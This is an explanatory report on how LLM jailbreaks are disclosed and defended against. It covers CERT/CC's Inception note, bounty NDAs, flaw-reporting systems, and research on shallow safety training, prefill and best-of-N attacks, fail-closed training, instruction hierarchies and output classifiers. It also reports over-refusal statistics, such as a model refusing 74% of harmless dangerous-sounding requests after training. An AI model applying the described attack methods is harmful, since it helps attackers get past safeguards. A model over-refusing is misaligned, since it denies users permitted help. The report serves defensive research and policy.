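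The weakest assumption is that a patch will fix the flaw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared a range of disclosure policies with typical flaws in machine-learning systems. It found that patches are often partial fixes that are expensive or reduce performance, and recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations instead. But a mitigation has no obvious completion date, so it is hard to say when an embargo should end. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks how an embargo would work when the flaw affects every customer who uses a model through its programming interface. Warning thousands of businesses in confidence is not very different from publishing the flaw.

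### The Inception note

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled two jailbreaks the way it handles software vulnerabilities. It published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) as vulnerability note VU#667211. One jailbreak is Inception, the nested-fiction technique. The other begins by asking the model how it should not answer a question. Different people reported them. Inception worked on eight vendors' products and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a "systemic weakness".

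| Vendor | Date of notification | Days before publication on 25 April | Response shown in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | None given | Unknown | None |

X had about a third as long to respond as OpenAI did. The staggered dates matter less for a jailbreak than for a flaw in an email program, because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer can use whichever chatbot still gives it. A quick fix at one company therefore does very little to protect the public until the others fix the problem too.

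DeepSeek sent the only statement in the note. The reporter's example apparently showed the model revealing internal parameters and its hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and nothing had leaked, so it considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. It said it would keep improving the model's protections. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, but also names it among the affected vendors in its opening list.

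DeepSeek had not denied that the technique worked. The note presumably lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" because a company that doesn't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities can truthfully say that no vulnerability affects it. There is no sign that the label affected how the jailbreak was fixed, though it did change the public record.

CERT Coordination Center also writes that various vendors provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". The vendor entries don't support this, since only DeepSeek's contains a statement, and it mentions no specific change. Some vendors may have replied privately or made repairs without replying. A software notice would normally list the version that contains the fix. This one doesn't specify which companies changed anything or whether they did more than block the reported wording, and it gives neither jailbreak a CVE number. We therefore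 can't learn much from it about how eight vendors handle the same report.

The jailbreak label does not fully explain the silence from companies. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier attack, much closer to an ordinary security finding, in which an invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead commercial language systems. A team led by Nicholas Boucher reported it to several companies but got little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

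### Papers and confidentiality agreements

Machine-learning and alignment researchers, by contrast, usually publish a jailbreak as a paper, with the method, the success rates and often the prompts, so that other researchers can check the result and build on it. Maple and colleagues observe that the teams behind the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks openly release their test prompts and judging software, and that the JailbreakBench team requires the same of submissions. If a jailbreak is evidence about how training works, it remains evidence after the vendor has blocked it, and keeping it secret mostly hinders research.

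The private bounties are at the other extreme. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from revealing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent, and OpenAI's puts all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report. Anthropic's rule uses the security term "vulnerabilities" but leaves out the security custom of letting the finder publish once the vendor has fixed the problem, so using the term evidently doesn't commit a company to the custom.

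Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that these agreements address the real danger that attackers will use a technique before the vendor can respond. They object that the agreements have no end date and leave unclear whether participants may report the same jailbreak to a second company. If participants may not, the agreements do the most damage when a technique works on many vendors' models, because more companies then need to hear about it.

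Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported jailbreaks themselves. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and his reports get more attention. But they write that even then, companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. They suspect this is partly because companies fear lawsuits, since acknowledging a danger creates a record that a plaintiff could use later. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it affected any particular report.

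Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. Anthropic calls the findings jailbreaks in both programmes, so the name can't explain why their terms differ.

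Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after its dispute with the US government. The kind of harm may also matter. When a jailbroken model finds a flaw in someone's software, the owner can patch it, and the model's answer gradually becomes less useful to attackers. A nerve agent recipe has no comparable fix. A company could reasonably want more secrecy for jailbreaks that produce such recipes, but that wouldn't justify stopping researchers from telling other vendors about them.

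### Why MLCommons keeps its attacks secret

A benchmark is harder to fit into the routine for disclosing software flaws than a single jailbreak is. Maple and colleagues argue that ordinary vulnerability disclosure is about reporting one defect, whereas a benchmark team publicly compares systems. The finder of a defect publishes after the vendor patches it, but there is no point at which vendors have finished patching a benchmark, and the team also wants to use it to test later models.

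If MLCommons published its attack prompts, attackers could use them and developers could train their models on them. Such training could raise a model's score without making it harder to jailbreak in new ways. Maple and colleagues therefore want benchmark teams to decide separately whether to publish each kind of material, considering how severe the weakness is, how easily it transfers to other models, and whether anyone can patch it. They publish their overall scores, scoring rules and error rates, but don't disclose the prompts, the code or which attacks they used.

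Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the most likely one. For indiscriminate weapons, it publishes only results pooled across all the models, and it expects to continue doing so. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to become more open. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so it plans to publish these once it can give margins of error. How much to disclose therefore depends on who could make good use of the information, as well as on how severe the harm could be.

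The policy makes the benchmark harder to check because MLCommons shares the full evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Scrutiny so far has been modest, and has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations.

MLCommons also kept its attacks secret in version 0.5 of the benchmark, but gave a different reason, that it was "following cybersecurity norms". That explanation didn't fit well, since security researchers normally publish in the end. By October 2026, Maple and colleagues were instead explaining how benchmarking departs from those norms, but the practice had hardly changed, and they still withheld the attacks.

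### Flaw reports and legal protection

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed borrowing the useful parts of how software flaws are reported, without first deciding whether a jailbreak is a security problem or an alignment problem. In slides for *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, they name three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, there are few channels for reporting them, and outside testers have no legal protection. Their remedy, as summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), includes a standard report for flaws of any kind. Companies would offer bounties and protect researchers who act responsibly. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected organisation, including businesses that build on someone else's model.

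How a company classifies jailbreaks could directly hurt researchers by leaving their legal protection unclear. Many security programmes include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test a product within the rules. Testing a model's refusals requires asking for harmful answers, which usage policies forbid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the safe harbour may not clearly apply, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that offer it. Even if a company excludes them only to avoid paying for thousands of trivial reports, a careful researcher may be unsure whether reporting a serious jailbreak is safe.

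A company's promise can't solve every legal problem. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime regardless of intent, so a researcher who saves such material from a model as evidence may break the law. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found guidance on this in only one of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed.

Those twelve systems differ widely. Three accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate in some way with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has 53. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

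FLARE-AI is an open-source system built to replace the separate forms, and it can send one report to several places. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on its design. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted more detail, so the form has six required fields and shows others depending on the answers. The system accepts reports of any flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define as conditions that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The reporter still classifies the flaw first, but the classification decides which questions come next, not whether anyone will accept the report.

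FLARE-AI can also pass reports to CERT/CC, where experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected vendors if they think it is warranted. They can also issue CVE numbers, according to CMU, the university that hosts CERT/CC. A jailbreak could therefore end up in the CVE catalogue even if the person who reported it didn't call it a vulnerability.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026, and that it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Better delivery would save researchers a lot of work, but it may not lead to many more fixes. CERT/CC notified seven vendors about the 2025 jailbreaks, but the public record contains only one reply.

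Other proposals cover what happens after a vendor receives a report. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) recommends an adjudication process to decide which reported flaws are valid, so that a vendor like DeepSeek would not decide alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify affected companies and governments simultaneously under a limited embargo, and publish how long each model's repairs take. Outsiders could then measure whether vendors act faster on the jailbreaks they class as vulnerabilities, which isn't currently possible.

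### When a technique transfers and the repair is partial

Pliny the Liberator, who later claimed to have bypassed Fable 5, used to publish jailbreaks immediately. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that in August 2025 he announced on X that he had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, around the day of their release, even though OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Because OpenAI had released the weights, a private report might have helped it improve its next model but couldn't have fixed the copies people had already downloaded.

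In July 2026, Pliny reportedly withheld what he described as a universal jailbreak, citing the political climate. Outsiders can't tell from such an announcement whether the technique was universal. Coordinated disclosure also requires giving the vendor the details. If the vendor doesn't get them, the weakness stays open for the next person who finds it.

That may not take long. On a mailing list for open-source security, Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued against embargoes for software flaws that people find with AI. Several groups using language models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too without telling anyone. If other people find a technique independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance that at least one of them has it after $T$ days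 is

$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If rediscoveries happen once every hundred days on average, the chance of at least one is about 39% after 50 days, the time most vendors had in the Inception case, and about 97% after a year. Nobody knows the true rate for jailbreaks, and it must vary widely, but this difference may explain why a short embargo can be worthwhile even when permanent secrecy is not.

Bachmeyer's solution is to refuse the embargo and write the patch in public as quickly as possible. This suits software because a patch that removes the flaw soon follows publication. Publishing a jailbreak would give attackers the whole technique at once, even though the repair might be only partial.

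Publishing a jailbreak does more damage when other jailbreaks are harder to find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every leading model remained vulnerable, but that the time needed to jailbreak some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Publishing an old jailbreak gives attackers little if anyone with some skill can find a new one in 10 minutes, but if finding one takes an expert most of a working day, publication gives it to people who could never have found it themselves. Better defences therefore strengthen the case for keeping a working technique secret.

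The main argument against secrecy is that a vendor has less reason to hurry if it knows the finder can never publish. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI involved a chemical weapon, and still no person replied. Customers and governments also can't judge a risk they haven't heard about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who feel ignored may publish everything, partly to force a fix.

Their preferred terms would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let the researcher describe the work broadly after a repair or a fixed period, depending on the agreement. This seems sensible for most jailbreaks, because the deadline keeps pressure on the vendor and attackers don't get a working prompt. It is riskier for the most dangerous techniques, because a skilled attacker can sometimes rebuild one from a general description. In those cases it would be safer to publish only that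 the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how the vendors responded, while independent reviewers check the details.

When a jailbreak technique works on several vendors' models, those vendors should at least hear about it at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Companies outside the agreement would still depend on a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or on the researcher contacting each of them.

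## Changing the model through training

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, change the safeguards around it, or do both. Calling the jailbreak an alignment problem suggests retraining, because it treats the jailbreak as a failure of training. But to choose what to train, the developer needs some idea of why the model failed to refuse, and researchers have several explanations.

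### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which later research still uses. One is competing objectives. Training teaches a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. The other is mismatched generalisation. A model gets its general abilities from a huge and varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one, so it can do many things that safety training never covered. For example, it may be able to read an obscure encoding but not have learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

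They tried 30 methods, including a few controls, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own red-teaming. Sent plainly, almost none of the requests got a harmful answer. The best methods combined several simpler ones and worked on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. (They counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate.)

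To test competing objectives, the researchers altered the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. One attack gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it worked on 25% of requests. When they reversed the rules, it worked on none. Another attack told the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. It worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the phrase was a plain greeting. A difference of five requests is weak evidence on its own.

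The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from encoded requests. GPT-4 could interpret them and gave harmful answers to about a third, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, usually couldn't interpret them. GPT-4 therefore had a weakness that the less capable model lacked, and Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would not solve the problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the same explanation with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

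Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, or fragments of text, in an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a version of the model without safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers made it start with a refusal phrase. The rate fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

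A little probability shows why this is fragile. Let $\pi(h|x)$ be the chance that the model gives the harmful answer $h$ to the request $x$. It is the chance of writing the first token, $h_1$, times the chance of writing the rest once that token is there:

$$\pi(h|x) = \pi(h_1|x)\,\pi(h_{>1}|x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one. If an attacker gets the model past the opening in some other way, it is as likely as before to continue. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Attacks succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57% with forty.

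Ordinary training does little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. People don't write sample answers that give the first step of harmful instructions and then refuse to go on. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so training almost never penalises what would come next.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallow in this sense, but it cites the 2024 work as evidence. That work used small open models, and it is less certain how well the description fits the best commercial ones.

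### A jailbreak as alignment towards a harmful goal

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, start from the attacker's side. They describe a jailbreak as a kind of alignment that happens while the model is in use and that aims at harm:

1. An attacker has a harmful request $x$ and adds some text $q$ to it.
2. Each addition earns a reward, $R(x,q)$, which is higher when the target model is more likely to give the harmful answer.
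3. A second language model, the prompter, writes the additions. $\rho_0(q|x)$ is the chance that it writes $q$ before anyone adapts it.
4. The attacker looks for an adapted prompter, $\rho$, that earns a high reward but still writes natural-sounding text:

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho}[R(x,q)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how much the attacker cares about natural-sounding text. The solution is to take the original prompter and give more weight to additions that earn more:

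$$\rho^*(q|x) \propto \rho_0(q|x)\,e^{R(x,q)/\beta}$$

In safety training, developers often use an objective that rewards good behaviour and penalises moving too far from the original model. The attacker uses an objective of the same form but with a different reward, and adjusts the prompt instead of the weights.

Sampling from the ideal prompter is too hard in practice, so the attacker draws $N$ additions from the ordinary one and keeps the best. Beetham and colleagues prove that this falls short of the ideal by at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*,\rho_0)/(N-1)$, so doubling the number of attempts roughly halves this bound. With GPT-2, a 2019 model, as the prompter, a single attempt worked 33% of the time on average across six small target models, and 100 attempts produced at least one success on 79% of requests. Against GPT-4.1, the figure for 100 attempts was 37%. Beetham and colleagues judged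 success from keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens, so some of these answers may have begun by agreeing to the request but contained nothing harmful.

The proof explains why plain repetition gets close to the best possible attack. It explains less well why safety training fails, because even the best possible attack on a well-trained model might be weak.

To do that, they define a "Safety-Net" as the difference between the harmful reward that a fully unsafe model would earn and the reward that the safety-trained model earns after someone retrains it towards harm. A larger difference means a safer model. They prove an upper limit on the difference and treat a higher limit as a good sign, but the actual difference could still be small. The experiments are more encouraging, because models with higher estimated scores were generally harder to jailbreak, although Pythia-7B scored fairly high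 and was among the easiest. If the measure becomes more reliable, developers could use it to spot a weak model during training, before anyone attacks it.

### Adversarial training and its costs

The most direct fix is to train the model on attacks. In an early example, Wei and colleagues tested role-play attacks from a public website. The strongest worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 but none with Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless request in the same format, and the training didn't carry over to other attacks, at least one of which worked for every harmful request.

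Newer methods are meant to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the numbers that represent the words of a prompt to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same with the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Both take less computation than searching for real prompts that produce harmful answers.

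Qi and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They used only 256 harmful examples, plus ordinary ones to preserve the model's other behaviour. The success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of an automated search for adversarial strings fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The training seemed to have little effect on ordinary performance, as the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* combines a similar kind of training with "unlearning", which tries to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

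Training on interrupted answers can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a larger drawback that the win rate did not show. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared several methods on five open models and included a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama3-8B refused 2% of these requests before training on interrupted answers and 74% after it.

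### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong also propose a repair of their own. Engineers say that a system fails open if a fault lets people through and fails closed if a fault keeps them out. Refusal in current models fails open, they argue, because it depends too heavily on one internal feature. Researchers can estimate this feature, the "refusal direction", by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful prompts that it refuses:

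$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the activations that the prompt $x$ produces at a given point in the model. If researchers remove this direction while the model runs, the model mostly stops refusing. Six quite different jailbreaks all weakened the direction, by up to 83%.

The repair builds spare ones. Each round has three steps:

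1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations on harmful prompts, along with every direction from earlier rounds.
3. Retrain the model to refuse without them, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original.

After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison version, where each round disabled only the newest direction, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. This is good evidence that the redundancy is real, though the last five directions were barely active on ordinary harmful prompts and may contribute little.

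The table gives averages over the five models, with six kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| Interrupted answers | 11.1% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 53.6% | 5.3% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

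Fail-closed training has the best results of the four methods, but it nearly triples the number of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the models refuse. Coalson and Hong report 88.5% compliance with harmless requests, but that figure averages these requests with ordinary ones, which makes the increase in refusals look smaller. Their training data also included 200 prompts from the collection that supplied the 50 test prompts, which probably improved the results. The advantage over LAT in attack success rate is small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.051$).

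The method held up fairly well against repeated attempts. When attackers tried 7,200 random variations of each harmful prompt on Llama2-7B, they got at least one harmful answer for 14% of prompts, down from 98%. But when attackers could write the opening of the answer, the repaired Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers more than 83% of the time. All the models were fairly small, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and may encode refusal differently.

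### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers already train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the approach to a 2024 project that taught GPT-3.5 three levels of priority using invented conflicts between instructions. This kind of training has not worked reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models let a user's request override instructions that should have prevailed.

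The approach is attractive because one repair could cover several problems. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks of hidden instructions can all count as failures to follow the ranking. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put this to the test by retraining GPT-5-Mini. Their ranking has OpenAI's system message at the top and text from tools, such as a search engine, at the bottom. Let $A_0$ be every response the model could give, and $S_i$ the responses that would satisfy source $i$. Going down the ranking, the model keeps only the responses that also satisfy the next source:

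$$A_i = A_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

If that would leave no response at all, the model ignores the source and $A_i$ stays equal to $A_{i-1}$.

So the model follows a lower source unless that would conflict with a higher one. Taken literally, this rule gives planted text too much authority. If a recruiter asks the model to score a pile of CVs and never tells it not to approve anyone, a hidden line telling it to approve one candidate conflicts with nothing, so under the rule the model would obey. In OpenAI's tests, however, the trained model does learn to ignore planted instructions, so the training seems to be stricter than the rule.

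In each training task, a trusted source sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering only in a certain format. Another AI model, which has no safeguards, writes a message from a less trusted source to try to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. This attacking model tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them. A short program then checks whether GPT-5-Mini followed the rule. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as when the system message says a password is not confidential, and GPT-5-Mini loses reward if it refuses those.

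| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe answers, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on a separate test for needless refusals | 91% | 90% |
| Win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat | 71% | 66% |

The training caused almost no additional needless refusals by this measure. But in ordinary conversation, the model did worse than the older one and scored lower on a measure of users' preferences. About one in eight human attacks still worked. The model also became no better at resolving conflicts between OpenAI's system message and a business's instructions.

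### Training models to reason about their rules

Deliberative alignment is based on the idea that a model might be better at recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form if it first reasoned about what the request would lead to. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, developers give a strong reasoning model many requests, each with the relevant safety policies, and save its reasoning and answers. They then train a model on these records so that it learns to identify and apply the right policy without having every policy in every prompt.

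In principle, training a model to reason about consequences should help it recognize harmful requests in new phrasings better than training it to refuse certain words. A model that consults a policy may also refuse fewer harmless requests, because it can notice that the policy allows them. In an OpenAI test, a model with a safety policy in its system message gave far fewer unsafe answers and remained helpful. This is encouraging, but the model could read the policy during the test, and its extra training was in ranking instructions by priority.

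One weakness is that the records are only as good as the model that writes them. In the experiments on deliberative alignment, smaller teacher models gave more harmful answers, which could end up in the training data. Another weakness is that good reasoning doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identified harmful prompts and, for most of their reasoning, appeared set to refuse. The internal signs of refusal then dropped sharply just before the answer began.

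*ShallowDefend* tries to make the decision explicit by training the model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The effect of the training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then gradually disappears. The paper presents this as removing the single point of attack, but the training may only have moved that point to the decision, because an attacker who gets the model to make the wrong decision would meet little resistance afterwards.

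### What training cannot guarantee

All of these methods make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived their result about such training by treating a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

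Safety training makes $\alpha$, the weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt shifts the weights. After a prompt $s$, the odds in favour of the bad component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

An attacker can therefore write sentences that the bad component would be much more likely to produce than the good one. If the bad component starts with probability $\alpha$ and each sentence adds $\beta$ to its log odds, the attacker needs about $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$ sentences to reach even odds. With $\beta = 1$, that is about 7 sentences when $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and about 14 when it is one in a million. In this simplified version of the argument, if the behaviour becomes a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs about seven more sentences.

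The theorem applies only if the bad component is clearly bad on average and stays distinguishable from the good one by at least $\beta$ per sentence, however long the prompt gets, so a small chance of a bad answer isn't enough. To extend the result to conversations or to models with a protective system prompt, Wolf and colleagues also assume a limit on how much the evidence from each sentence can vary. They found some support for their assumptions in Meta's LLaMA models, where prompts built by their method brought out bad behaviour. It is much less clear that a current model with several overlapping refusal mechanisms divides neatly into two components. The result also covers only the model, not a product in which a classifier blocks the prompt.

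In the paper's preliminary findings, training with human ratings seemed to make the bad component easier to distinguish, which would raise $\beta$ and shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argued more broadly in November that nobody can guarantee that a model will stay aligned across open-ended conditions of use. Part of the argument is that checking whether a neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard even for simple networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For the most general systems, no program can always give the answer. Training can't provide the guarantee either, because it uses a finite set of examples and ratings that only approximate what people want. Even a model that fails once in a million requests will fail about a hundred times a day if it handles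 a hundred million requests daily.

Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow goals under restricted conditions and that many uses don't need perfection. The computational results are about the worst case, and they don't prevent a developer from gathering strong evidence about one model and one kind of harm. But they count against any claim to have fixed jailbreaks for good. A low average failure rate is also less reassuring for jailbreaks than for ordinary errors, because attackers look for the rare failures.

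Großmann also cites a result showing that if an AI system can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. This applies to the refusals in the tables above. Better training can stop a model from refusing plainly harmless questions. But for knowledge useful to both defenders and attackers, a developer has to accept some misuse, refuse some legitimate users, or find out more about who is asking.

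### Who retrains, and how they judge the result

People who call jailbreaks a security problem also propose retraining. Guo and colleagues used a single round of training against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, the failure most often called a security problem, and they describe the results as "safety and security gains". OWASP also calls for retraining in its security list. Fail-closed alignment borrows its main idea from the design of traditional safety mechanisms.

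Alignment researchers mostly judge their fixes by attack success rate. Coalson and Hong saved a version of the model after each round of training and chose the one with the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of prompts. Beetham and colleagues criticize earlier research for focusing on how often attacks work and offering little explanation of why, but they also use attack success rates to evaluate Safety-Net.

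The alignment view does lead researchers to take some extra measurements. Qi and colleagues compared their retrained model with the untrained one token by token and found that the training now affected much later parts of a harmful answer. The comparison matters because a model could also lower its attack success rate by learning to recognise the attacks in the test. A security team that only needed to know whether the attacks still worked would have less reason to make this comparison.

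Practical constraints can shape the training more than either label does. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks, even though jailbreaks were one of the problems they hoped to solve. A short program can check whether a PIN leaked, but deciding whether an answer is harmful usually requires another AI model as a judge. The model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. So they trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks involving passwords and formatting rules, then tested whether it had also become better at refusing harmful requests.

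## Filters, monitoring and limits placed around the model

A developer can make a product safer without retraining the model inside it. In Anthropic's tests of plainly harmful requests, Fable 5.1 without added instructions or filters responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where the models receive hidden instructions for handling such requests, the two scored 99.53% and 99.54%. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Visitors to the site would not have noticed that the underlying model had become slightly worse at refusing.

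Classifiers, account bans and permission settings can work even when a jailbreak has completely defeated the model's safety training because, unlike hidden instructions, they mostly don't depend on the model following instructions.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. Training then goes as follows:

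1. A language model without safety training writes requests that fall under each rule, and answers to them.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, or wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers see the same content in many forms.
3. Another language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones.
4. Researchers add a large pool of harmless text and train two classifiers on the whole collection, one for prompts and one for answers.

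The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users see the answer as it appears and nobody can take back what they have read. It therefore produces a score, $z_t$, after every token, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability that the complete answer is harmful. If the probability passes a threshold, the answer stops there. One high score is enough to end an answer, so the training gradually shifts from judging each score separately to judging the highest score so far:

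$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\,\max_{\tau \le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, a single false alarm early in a harmless answer counts against the classifier for the rest of that answer.

### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and people often quote the results as though they came from one. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got the system to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants knew how the system worked, and after a first submission they learned which answers had passed.

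Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to jailbreak a model protected by prototype filters. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it impractical to sell.

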